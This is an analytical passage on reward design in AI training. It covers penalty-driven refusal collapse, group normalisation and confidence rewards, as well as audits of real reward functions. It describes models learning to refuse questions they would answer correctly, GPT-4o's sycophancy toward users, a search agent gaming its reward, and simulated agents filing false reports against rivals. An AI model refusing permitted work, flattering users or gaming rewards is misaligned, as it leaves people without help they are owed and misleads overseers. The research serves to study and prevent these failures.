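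The evidence that TIAR improves on TruthRL is weak. TIAR had the higher F1 score on only 17 of the 31 sets, and each result comes from a single training run. Accuracy on one set was 54% without the bonus, 37% with three tenths of it, 56% with half of it and 55% with all of it. The drop to 37% suggests that training was unstable or that chance had a large effect.

### How a penalty can end in refusal

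A larger penalty can have a much worse result. Che and colleagues show how training can lead a model to refuse nearly every question, including those it would almost certainly get right. Their explanation requires three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The model uses the same few parameters to decide whether to answer different questions, and its internal measure of confidence can vary only within fixed limits. They call this a shared bounded readout.
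- Refusing is a separate action, which ends the attempt and scores zero.

Suppose the support desk's assistant gets 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of answering each of the 20 easy ones correctly and a 25% chance on each of the 80 hard ones. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5, so the threshold for answering is 82%. Answering an easy question scores 0.95 − 0.225 = +0.725 points on average, and answering a hard one scores 0.25 − 3.375 = −3.125.

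| What the assistant does | Easy questions answered | Hard questions answered | Average reward per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 20 | 80 | −2.36 |
| Answers half of each kind | 10 | 40 | −1.18 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | 20 | 0 | +0.15 |

An assistant that goes from answering everything to refusing everything makes 94% of the possible improvement in reward, while its coverage, the share of questions it answers, falls from 100% to zero. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it rise steeply and then level off, as it does in successful training. Che and colleagues prove that under their conditions the average reward approaches zero roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time, so doubling the training time about halves the remaining loss.

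### Why the KL term does not prevent it

The KL term is supposed to stop a policy from moving so far from its starting point. To see why it fails here, let p be the probability that the model answers a question, and write it as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

where v can be any number. A high v means that the model nearly always answers, and a very negative v means that it nearly always refuses. In the simplest version of training, v changes in proportion to

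$$p(1-p)\left[m - \beta(v-v_0)\right]$$

Here m is the average reward for answering, v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the weight on the KL term. Inside the brackets, m pushes v down when answering loses points on average, while the KL term pulls v back towards v₀, more strongly the further v has moved. The factor outside the brackets, p(1 − p), multiplies both effects. It is close to zero when the model almost never answers, so both effects nearly disappear.

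The next table applies this to the 100 questions. For simplicity, the model has the same chance of answering each of them, which starts at 88%, and β is 0.01.

| Chance of answering | p(1 − p) | Effect of the reward on v | Effect of the KL term on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.106 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.59 | +0.005 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.023 | +0.0007 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | −0.0002 | +0.00001 |

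The KL term's effect always stays below 5% of the reward's. In theory the two eventually balance, but Che and colleagues estimate that at this β they do so only when the chance of answering is around one in ten trillion.

The KL term is weak because it averages over the model's current behaviour, so behaviour that the model has almost abandoned hardly counts. A model that first answered 88% of the time and now refuses everything has a KL divergence of only 2.1. With a β of 0.01, this lowers the combined score by only 0.02, while refusing everything raises the average reward by 2.07. A KL term that averaged over the starting model's behaviour would grow without limit as the model stopped answering, which would keep the chance of answering roughly proportional to β. Developers don't normally use that version.

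If every question had its own v, training would raise v for the easy questions, where m is positive, and lower it for the hard ones, so the same formula would give good results. Collapse occurs only if the questions share parameters. In Che and colleagues' model, v = a + bφ, where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the model's confidence, and a and b are the same for all questions. Training on the hard questions lowers a, which makes the model less likely to answer the easy ones too. A large enough b would let it answer only when φ is high, but b changes very slowly once the model has almost stopped answering.

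### When group normalisation changes the penalty

GRPO can also override the penalty that the developer chose. Suppose it samples eight replies to one question, and seven are refusals and one is a wrong answer. The wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1, 4.5 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the only nonzero reward. If the single answer is right instead, its advantage is +2.65.

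When answers are this rare, the model therefore trains as if λ were 1, and its threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50%. If the model has a 60% chance of getting a question right, answering it has an expected score of −1.2 under the developer's rule. But the expected advantage of answering is positive (0.6 × 2.65 − 0.4 × 2.65 = +0.53), so training makes the model more likely to answer.

Once the model answers more often, several answers appear in the same group. The size of the penalty then matters again, and training makes answering less likely. For questions with a chance of success between 50% and 82%, the answer rate settles at a level that is lower for larger groups. A developer who doubled the number of samples to get more reliable estimates would also make the model refuse more of these questions.

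The model learns nothing from a group of eight refusals, so some developers discard such groups and sample again. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't prevent the collapse, because the average change per sampled reply stays the same. Resampling only concentrates the useful replies in fewer training steps.

### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues tested the effect of group normalisation in a small experiment. They left a language model unchanged and trained only a four-parameter rule that decided whether to answer, using groups of 64 and 256 replies and penalties of 1, 4 and 9. When answers were rare, the direction and speed of training did not depend on the penalty at any point they measured. The answer rate below which the penalty stops mattering should be inversely proportional to the group size, and it fell by a factor of 3.8 when they quadrupled the group.

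The researchers then trained entire models to answer general-knowledge questions, with λ at 4.5. The original model got about 80% of the training questions right 15% to 35% of the time, and the rest right at least 90% of the time. The first token of every reply had to be one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of an answer directly. These runs compared each reply's reward with the average of the others but, unlike GRPO, did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation can't have caused the results.

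All three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same results. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps, and after 8,000 steps it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers made the model answer anyway at several points, 256 times per question, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time on average.

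To find the cause, the researchers repeated each run without the reward from the hard questions but kept the KL term for them. The median probability of answering an easy question stayed at 1.000 throughout, so the losses on the hard questions had made the model refuse the easy ones. At the end of the original runs, the reward no longer affected the model's parameters, and the part of the KL term that concerns answering or refusing had almost no effect on them.

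A model with 7 billion parameters was more cautious from the start, answering only about half of the easy questions when it could refuse. It also stopped answering within ten steps, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. A developer who stopped training after 5,000 steps would have had a model that answered almost nothing. The model recovered some time after step 6,300. By the end the median probability was back at 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so many easy questions still went unanswered. One run isn't enough to tell how often or how soon a larger model recovers.

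These experiments are strong tests of the mechanism, because the researchers measured the knowledge the model retained and removed the suspected cause in a matched run. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training, because both models belong to one family and the researchers chose the mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points. Commercial models also refuse with no set wording and at any point in a reply, and nobody has tested whether the collapse happens when the decision to answer or refuse has no fixed place.

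Che and colleagues see no conflict between their results and TruthRL's success. At λ = 1, answering everything loses points overall only if the model is wrong more than half the time, which may not have been true of TruthRL's training questions. Group normalisation also does no harm at λ = 1, because it leaves the penalty at 1. In their simulations, which support this explanation, the model would get 55% of the questions right, and the same system refused everything at λ = 4.5 but behaved almost ideally at λ = 1.

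However, a penalty of 1 is not safe for every set of questions. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that scores answers the same way as TruthRL, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when the test came out in 2025. Che and colleagues infer that the others would increasingly refuse to answer if they were trained on such questions. The inference assumes that each model refuses whenever its confidence is below a sharp threshold, and nobody has tested it by training models on such questions.

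### Asking for confidence instead

Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove the option of refusing during training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$2y + 1 - (y-c)^2$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last part is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. Only after training does the developer apply a threshold and withhold answers with low confidence.

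Under this reward, a model scores highest on average by reporting its true chance of being right. For a question it gets right 30% of the time, the expected value of 1 − (y − c)² is 0.79 if it reports 0.3 and 0.43 if it reports 0.9. Without the 2 points for a right answer, the model could score 1.0 by giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting zero confidence, which is more than the 0.79 it would average for an honest attempt. With those points, the honest attempt is worth 0.6 + 0.79 = 1.39 on average.

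A wrong answer still carries a penalty, but training doesn't stall as it does when the model stops answering, because every question produces an answer to check. The developer can also change the penalty later by moving the threshold, without retraining the model.

In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In the single run with the larger model, coverage reached 98% and accuracy reached 94%, with an error of 0.05.

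These figures show that the model kept answering, but they are weaker evidence that its confidence was accurate. A model that was right 69% of the time and reported 0.69 for every question would have an error of 0.21. If Che and colleagues measured accuracy and error on the same questions, the smaller model did no better than this. They also calculated the confidence from the model's internal state with a separate formula, so they didn't test whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

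Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, also keep the decision to abstain out of the model's training. They train a small network to estimate, from the model's internal state, the chance that the answer in progress will be right. If the estimate drops below a chosen threshold, a program stops the model partway through its answer. On a set of olympiad problems, a Phi-3 model was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the program stopped nine answers in ten, 64% of the rest were right, compared with 34% under the other methods they tried. The language model never receives a penalty, so it can't learn to avoid hard problems, and a developer can lower the threshold if too few answers get through.

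### Penalties on actions

A penalty can also apply to how a model does a task. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps, such as running commands on a computer. A program checked each action against fixed rules and deducted points for forbidden ones, such as deleting files without good reason. The agent still earned a reward for completing the task. Li and Shi normalised the task reward and the deductions separately, and applied each deduction only to the text of the forbidden action.

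Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls and deals with customer service on users' behalf. The company therefore has an interest in showing that training can make such agents follow rules. Li and Shi directed a coding agent, which ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

The main test used a model with 4 billion parameters and TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The table gives averages over five runs.

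| Result | Reward for the task only | With penalties for harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80% without the agent doing less. The difference in completed tasks was smaller than the variation between runs. However, both agents failed about nine in ten tasks, so the test can't show whether the penalties would hinder an agent that usually succeeds.

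An agent can become more active without doing more useful work. In another experiment, on repairing software, the number of productive actions rose from about 1.5 per attempt to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but the agent still repaired almost nothing. Part of the rise came directly from the reward, which also gave credit for some of the actions that Li and Shi counted as productive.

On simpler administrative and customer-service tasks, agents trained with only a task reward completed most of the work but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. Li and Shi's full method, which included credit for following the rules and a few demonstrations of correct behaviour, kept the success rate high and almost eliminated violations. Penalties without these additions did not work reliably.

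Li and Shi got a very different result when they removed the reward for success. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, deducting points for each faulty step and giving no reward for progress or a finished proof. The success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs. An attempt can only lose points under this scheme, so the safest policy is to do nothing. When they added credit for each step towards a proof, the model still collapsed in two runs but learned to prove every theorem in the third. The model kept working in every run under all three reward schemes they tried without a penalty.

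A reward for success doesn't always prevent inaction. In a simulation of airline customer service, Li and Shi penalised breaches of general rules, such as acting before confirming. Within a few rounds of training, the agent learned to avoid every breach by never taking the risky actions. Rules from the airline's own policies avoided this problem. For example, the agent had to look up a reservation before changing it, which a correct change requires in any case. But the agent did no better with these rules than with the task reward alone, because the hard part was working out which permitted change the customer wanted.

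Li and Shi also tried letting the model judge its own violations. It caught every real violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false alarms. An agent trained on these judgements still completed no tasks, which Li and Shi attribute to the false alarms. Fixed rules gave an average success rate of 33%, with a standard deviation of 47 points over three runs. One run with 100% success and two with 0% would produce these figures, so the claim that fixed rules worked every time is doubtful.

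### Repeat offenders and rejected candidates

An asymmetric penalty can help distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate abuse. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes simulated markets in which AI agents compete and can report each other for breaking rules. Under the simplest system, any agent that another reports has to leave. Agents that had learned bad behaviour in unrelated training filed false reports to remove competitors. In two of the three simulations, honest agents were removed almost as fast as dishonest ones.

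Ye and Steinhardt found that a system resisted abuse better if it kept a reliability score for each agent and deducted more for each successive false report. An honest agent that makes an occasional mistake loses little, while an agent that keeps making false reports soon loses its influence. The best system removed half as many honest agents as the simplest one for the same share of dishonest agents. The penalties changed how much weight the system gave an agent's reports and did not train the agents, so these results can't show whether a similar penalty in a training reward would avoid collapse.

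Jain, Singhvi and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that is closer to training but much weaker in *A Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*. They trained a small model to accept or reject job applicants, and say that aggressive penalties in early experiments made the model too negative. They give no figures for those experiments, so readers can't tell which penalty was responsible or how large the effect was.

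The final reward for the decision was +2 for accepting a qualified applicant, 0 for rejecting an unqualified one, −1 for accepting an unqualified one and −2 for rejecting a qualified one. To maximise this reward, a model should accept anyone with more than a 20% chance of being qualified. Yet in a test on 104 artificial applications, the trained model accepted no unqualified applicants and rejected about nine of the 61 qualified ones. It had rejected the same number of qualified applicants before reinforcement learning, which increased the total of correct decisions by only two. The final reward therefore did not favour the model's caution, which probably came from the earlier training on examples.

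### What separates caution from inaction

The average value of an attempt matters more than the penalty ratio alone. With the assistant's easy and hard questions, answering everything breaks even at λ = 1 if 36% are easy, but at λ = 4.5 if 81% are. A developer can calculate the average before training by having the original model answer a sample of the questions. If it is negative, the developer can lower the penalty, add easier questions, or remove the option of refusing during training and apply a threshold afterwards. Adding easy questions is less certain to work than removing the option, because it only changes where training starts to drift.

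The effect of a penalty also depends on the alternatives to the penalised behaviour. An agent that loses points for deleting files can usually do its task in another way, but a model that loses points for wrong answers can't choose to be right, so refusing is the quickest way to avoid the loss. Li and Shi's agent became more active under penalties on specific commands, but it stopped acting when the rules made all the necessary actions risky. A developer who adds a penalty should therefore check that the model can complete the task without incurring it, and that the reward for success still justifies the attempt.

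No experiment has yet trained full language models on the same questions with a series of different penalties, so it is unclear how large λ can be before justified caution becomes excessive refusal. Reward and accuracy on the remaining answers can rise in both cases, so they don't distinguish between the two. Forcing the model to answer the questions it refused, as Che and colleagues did, is a more direct test because it shows how often the model would have been right. If that share is below λ/(1+λ), the model was right to refuse under the scoring rule. If it is well above, as it was for the 500 easy questions, the model has learned to withhold answers that the rule was meant to reward.

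## Reports from developers and audits of reward functions in use

Companies rarely publish the reward functions they use to train their commercial models, so outsiders learn about them mainly when something goes wrong. Academic papers more often print the whole formula, which lets anyone calculate which behaviour it rewards.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

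A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a composite reward that scores each response in training on several signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

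Adding a reward signal can weaken the influence of an existing one even if nobody lowers the existing signal's weight. Suppose a reply that corrects a user's mistake scores 1 point more on the primary signal than a reply that agrees with the user, but 1.5 points less on a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the two signals are weighted equally, the agreeable reply scores half a point higher in total. If they also have the same spread and are uncorrelated, the primary signal's share of the variance in total reward falls from 100% to 50%.

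The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, among other things, so they were likely to favour a model trained on them. None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

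The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

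OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published neither the reward weights nor a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so the harm may have come from a combination. To separate the effects of feedback, memory and newer data, OpenAI would need eight training runs, one for each combination of including or omitting the three changes. It says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect.

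It is also unclear whether the weight was the main fault. If people tend to reward agreement, a thumbs-up is a poor measure of whether a reply helped them. A lower weight would reduce the damage but not improve the measure, and a developer would still need another way to detect flattery.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving systems. They studied ten of the reward functions closely, usually after writing to the papers' researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a car that completes its trip, one that crashes halfway and one that stays parked.

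A parked car is clearly better than a crashed one, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total. One of the seven came from a racing game, where a crash matters less. Another came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. That reward function gave 1 point for each metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage, which is equivalent to losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. Knox and colleagues estimated that a car that crashed halfway through a one-kilometre trip would score 501 points and a parked car would score zero.

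A completed trip scored 1,003, so a car that could finish safely still scored higher by avoiding a crash. The reward is dangerous when the car is unlikely to finish, because setting off still scores higher than staying put.

The other two rewards ranked the three outcomes correctly. To find out how much risk they allowed, Knox and colleagues calculated how likely a safe trip must be before driving scores as much as staying put. One of the rewards, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 point for reaching the other side and deducted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes four seconds and that the attempt ends after 20.

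| Outcome | Time | Arrival or collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Waits until time runs out | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If p is the chance of a safe crossing, driving and waiting score the same when

$$0.8p - 10.1(1-p) = -1, \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} = 0.835$$

The reward function therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six. At that rate, the car makes about five safe crossings of 20 metres for each crash. Including the 10 metres it covers before crashing, it travels about 0.11 kilometres per collision.

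The penalty ratio of 10 is less strict than it sounds. Even without the time penalty, the threshold would be 10/11, or 91%, which allows one crash in 11 attempts. The time penalty lowers the threshold because waiting loses more points than crossing does, just as a penalty for hand-overs would make advisers at the support desk take riskier tickets.

Knox and colleagues also estimated how often American drivers crash, including drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, whose estimated rate is roughly one crash every 2,000 kilometres. None of the nine rewards set a standard as safe as the drunk teenagers' driving. Even the strictest would give a higher score for driving than for not driving to a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they did. The collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to be about 180,000 points, instead of 10, to require driving as safe as theirs.

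Such a penalty could teach a car never to move, just as a language model can learn to refuse every question. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection and suggest starting from a system that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. A developer who raises the penalty gradually has to keep the temporary values separate from the final one, since only the final one describes acceptable driving.

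The penalties are probably low because of how researchers chose them. All eight teams that described their method adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. A reward chosen this way can work well with the learning method and roads used in testing, but may produce different behaviour with others.

These results describe reward formulas, not how cars behave on public roads. They depend on assumed distances and speeds, and they ignore discounting, the common training practice of giving later rewards less weight. But the gap between the rewards and human driving is too large for moderate changes in the assumptions to close. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still finds that researchers pay too little attention to designing driving rewards, and it lists conflicts between objectives among the difficulties.

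### A search agent that scored well with wrong answers

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a collection of texts. A reward for correct answers alone can't distinguish an agent that looks up the answer from one that guesses it from memory, so Verma added terms for good research habits:

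reward = correctness + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions

Correctness is scored from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the answer's words match a reference answer. Grounding measures how closely they match the passages the agent found. The three penalties are for the number of searches, repeating similar searches and badly formed commands.

The last four terms count whether or not the answer is right. Verma doesn't give the weights, but an example with invented ones shows how an agent could exploit this. In the example, grounding has a weight of 0.4 and each search lowers the reward by 0.1. A thorough agent makes three searches, has a grounding score of 0.7 and is right half the time. A hasty agent makes one search, copies a phrase from the first result, has a grounding score of 0.9 and is right 40% of the time.

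| Agent | Correctness | Grounding | Searches | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.50 | +0.28 | −0.30 | 0.48 |
| Hasty | 0.40 | +0.36 | −0.10 | 0.66 |

Verma's agent seems to have followed the same pattern. After 500 training steps, it answered about 26.8% of new questions correctly. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding to about 88%, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, its outputs ran past the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, and he concluded that the structure of the reward was the cause.

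He writes that the agent had learned to search a lot, but his figures show about one search per question at step 1,000, as one would expect from a penalty on searching. Some of the questions needed two or three searches, so the agent may have got fewer answers right because it searched too little.

Verma replaced the sum with a gate that makes the other terms depend on correctness:

$$\text{reward} = f + \frac{f}{1+e^{-f}} \times (\text{grounding} - \text{penalties})$$

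Here f is correctness, and the grounding and penalty terms include their weights. The fraction is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma preferred this gradual increase to a sudden switch because a nearly correct answer still gets some credit for good research.

With the gate, the thorough agent in the example scores 0.49 and the hasty one 0.48, so the thorough agent now wins. If the hasty agent were right 42% of the time instead of 40%, it would win again, although it would still be less accurate. An agent can therefore still give fewer right answers in return for a higher reward on each one, although Verma claims that it can no longer trade correctness for other points.

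The gate also cancels the penalties when the answer is wrong. An agent that can't answer correctly can search 20 times, repeat itself and still score zero, the same as if it had stopped after one search. Under the plain sum, the extra searches would have lowered its score.

Verma's later runs partly support the gate. Without it, the agent performed worse but training did not collapse, so the plain sum can't be the whole cause of the earlier collapses. An agent rewarded only for correctness searched far too often and collapsed by about step 600, which suggests that the extra terms were useful. It is unknown which of them mattered, because the run without grounding ran out of memory, Verma paused the run without the search penalty, and he had not started the run without the redundancy penalty.

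His accuracy figures are also uncertain. Two evaluations of one later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and he has not found out why they differ. The 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall he attributes to the reward.

### Switches, products and minimums

Other developers have also moved away from a plain sum. Suppose a customer asks the support desk's assistant how to get into a locked account that may belong to someone else. The table lists helpfulness and safety scores from 0 to 1 for four possible replies, with the winner under each rule in bold. The gate here gives a reply its helpfulness score if its safety score is at least 0.8, and zero otherwise.

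| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.00 | 0.30 | **1.30** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Instructions without the riskiest step | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | **0.35** | 0.50 | 0 |
| General advice | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.33 | **0.55** | 0 |
| Refusal with a number to call | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

A different reply wins under each rule. Changing the weights in the sum would not make either middle reply win. The full instructions win if safety has less than about 1.17 times the weight of helpfulness, and the refusal wins above that.

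Some researchers keep the weighted sum but choose the weights differently. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate responses on ten safety rules. It gives less weight to rules whose ratings are spread evenly over the scale, because those rules were worse at predicting which response people preferred. This made the combined score better at picking out safe responses, but the paper reports no model trained on it. The method could also fail, because a rule that gives every response the same rating gets the highest weight even though it doesn't help tell them apart.

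OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a response's safety score by its helpfulness score. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. When two prompts asked for the same details about igniting a firework material, an older model, o3, answered the one that read like a technical exercise and refused the other. The new reward is based on the response itself. A refusal can still earn points for helpfulness if it includes an explanation and offers a safe alternative.

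To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model, one with the old method and one with the new. They compared the two versions on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. The new version was safer on requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, about as safe on the rest, and more helpful overall. But the two versions also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning began, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from multiplying the scores.

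A product may also deter unsafe answers less than it seems to. Suppose a full answer scores 0.9 if it complies with the safety policy and zero if it seriously violates the policy, while a good refusal scores 0.4. Compared with refusing, a model that isn't sure where the policy draws the line gains 0.5 by answering safely and loses 0.4 by answering unsafely. The penalty ratio is 0.8, and answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of compliance is above 44%. A product of two non-negative scores can't fall below zero, so the loss is never more than the refusal would have scored, however dangerous the answer is. A developer who wants more caution could raise the score for refusals, but the model would then refuse more harmless requests too.

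**Switches and gates.** Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an older rule that switches between two rewards. A reply got only its safety score if its prompt was tagged as risky or that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it got only its helpfulness score. All four replies to the support customer have safety scores above 0.15, so if the prompt had no tag, the full instructions would score highest. With a tag, the refusal would score highest, and making it more helpful would not raise its reward.

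On Meta's safety test, 89% of the replies below the cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe replies. The other 45% would have earned their full helpfulness score if their prompts had no tag. The score also jumps at the cut-off. A reply with a helpfulness of 0.9 scores 0.9 if its safety is 0.16, but 0.14 if its safety is 0.14. Training therefore encourages safety scores to bunch just above the cut-off.

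A strict gate can also leave a model with nothing to learn from if every sampled reply scores zero. Verma warns that his gate can do this on very hard questions, and suggests first training on examples or giving partial credit. Constrained training avoids the gate's abrupt switch by adjusting the reward weights gradually.

**Minimums.** When the reward is the lowest of several scores, a model can raise it only by improving that score. The general advice in the table gets a reward of 0.55, and raising its safety score from 0.6 to 1 would not change that. If one grader is harsher than the others, its score will usually be the lowest and will therefore set the reward.

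In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of one reward model on the same data with different random starting points, and rewarded each response with the lowest of the five scores. A response that one copy scores too highly therefore gains nothing unless the other four also score it too highly. They checked the results with a much larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. With the minimum, a KL penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to stop the language model from getting worse as its reward rose, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also reduced performance. All five copies measured the same thing, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a minimum combines conflicting indicators.

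**Vetoes.** A developer can also train a model with a rubric, a checklist that a second model uses to grade each output. Some items can be vetoes, like some of the targets that Chinese township leaders faced.

Vetoes are risky because the grader makes mistakes. If a rubric has five vetoes, and the grader wrongly applies each one to 3% of good outputs, independently of the others, about 14% of good outputs will score zero. If long or unusual outputs trigger more of these false alarms, the model will learn to write short, conventional ones. The developer can estimate the false-alarm rate before training by running the grader on outputs that people have already approved.

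## Whether findings about people apply to trained systems

Developers use sums, gates and vetoes much like those managers use. Whether a developer can use a finding about employees to predict how a trained system will behave depends on why the employees behaved as they did. An adviser at the support desk may neglect care because it earns too few points, because she is tired or because she fears for her job, but only the first reason applies directly to a program in training.

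### The case for carrying the findings over

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract and concludes that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. A complete contract would fix the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify some of what matters. Developers face similar limits, except that they leave out what they can't turn into a reward that a program can learn from. Some contracts are incomplete on purpose because both sides expect to renegotiate, just as a developer may expect to revise a reward.

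Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model has been applied to self-driving cars. A developer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but not for making room for other drivers. A weak reward for speed may therefore work better than a strong one, and sometimes the developer should not reward speed at all.

They also argue that an AI system can have a conflict of interest with its designer, even though a worker has interests of her own and the system has only the goal its designer gave it. The system pursues the reward as written, which may differ from what the designer wants, and that difference creates a conflict even if the system never tries to deceive anyone.

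The prediction of neglect rests on the premises that the reward omits or undervalues something and that training raises the reward as written. The advice to use weak rewards also assumes that something other than the reward keeps the unmeasured work going. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers are content to do some work unpaid. A policy that simply maximises its reward has no such tendency, and halving every reward would not change which output is best.

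The KL term can make the third premise true by keeping the policy near its starting point. Halving every reward then has the same effect as doubling β, the weight on the KL term. In GRPO, however, group normalisation cancels the halving, so a developer who wants weak incentives has to raise β or stop training early.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) makes a more general argument about any system in which a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents on an imperfect proxy. In 1902, for example, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for rat tails. Residents cut off the tails and released the rats, and some bred rats for the bounty.

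Agents can be shaped by a measure without understanding it. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns have to race to reach one. One observer counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. Speed is a proxy for health, and John and colleagues argue that selection has favoured newborns with exceptionally strong forearms, even at the expense of the rest of the body. Training is similar because it makes high-scoring outputs more likely whether or not the model represents the score.

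According to John and colleagues, pressure towards failure arises when two things are both true: feedback on the proxy has consequences for the agents, and some ways of raising the proxy serve the goal less well than others. Training on a composite reward meets the first condition by design and usually meets the second. John and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in more complex systems but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

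Pressure doesn't always lead to failure. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong things may lose money and have to change its scheme. A model in training faces no similar check unless the developer tests it on something outside the reward. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, objects that whether a proxy fails depends on how broadly one views the system. For example, the newborn with strong forearms survives. This objection matters less for a trained model, because distortion there means behaviour that departs from what the designer wants.

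An argument that covers rats, opossums and language models can't be very specific. It gives a developer reason to expect some distortion, but not a way to predict its size or whether a penalty of three will make a model sensibly cautious or make it refuse everything.

### What each finding depends on

Workers get tired, dislike losses, think about their careers, know things their managers don't and care what others think of them. A policy has none of these traits by default, although a language model has learned from text written by people who have them. Training also has features that workplaces lack, such as gradients (calculated directions for adjusting the model's parameters), a limited number of sampled outputs and group normalisation. The table lists findings about people and the conditions they depend on.

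| Finding about people | What it depends on | Whether a policy in training meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| They neglect unmeasured work | Tasks compete for something scarce | Yes, when improving one part of an output makes another part worse |
| They refuse doubtful cases | Failure loses points and refusing is free | Yes, without any fear of loss |
| They keep a safety margin | Falling short loses more than overshooting, and results are uncertain | Yes, in theory |
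| They work harder when pay is described as a possible loss | Loss aversion | No |
| They hold back to keep next year's target low | They look ahead to later targets | Not by default |
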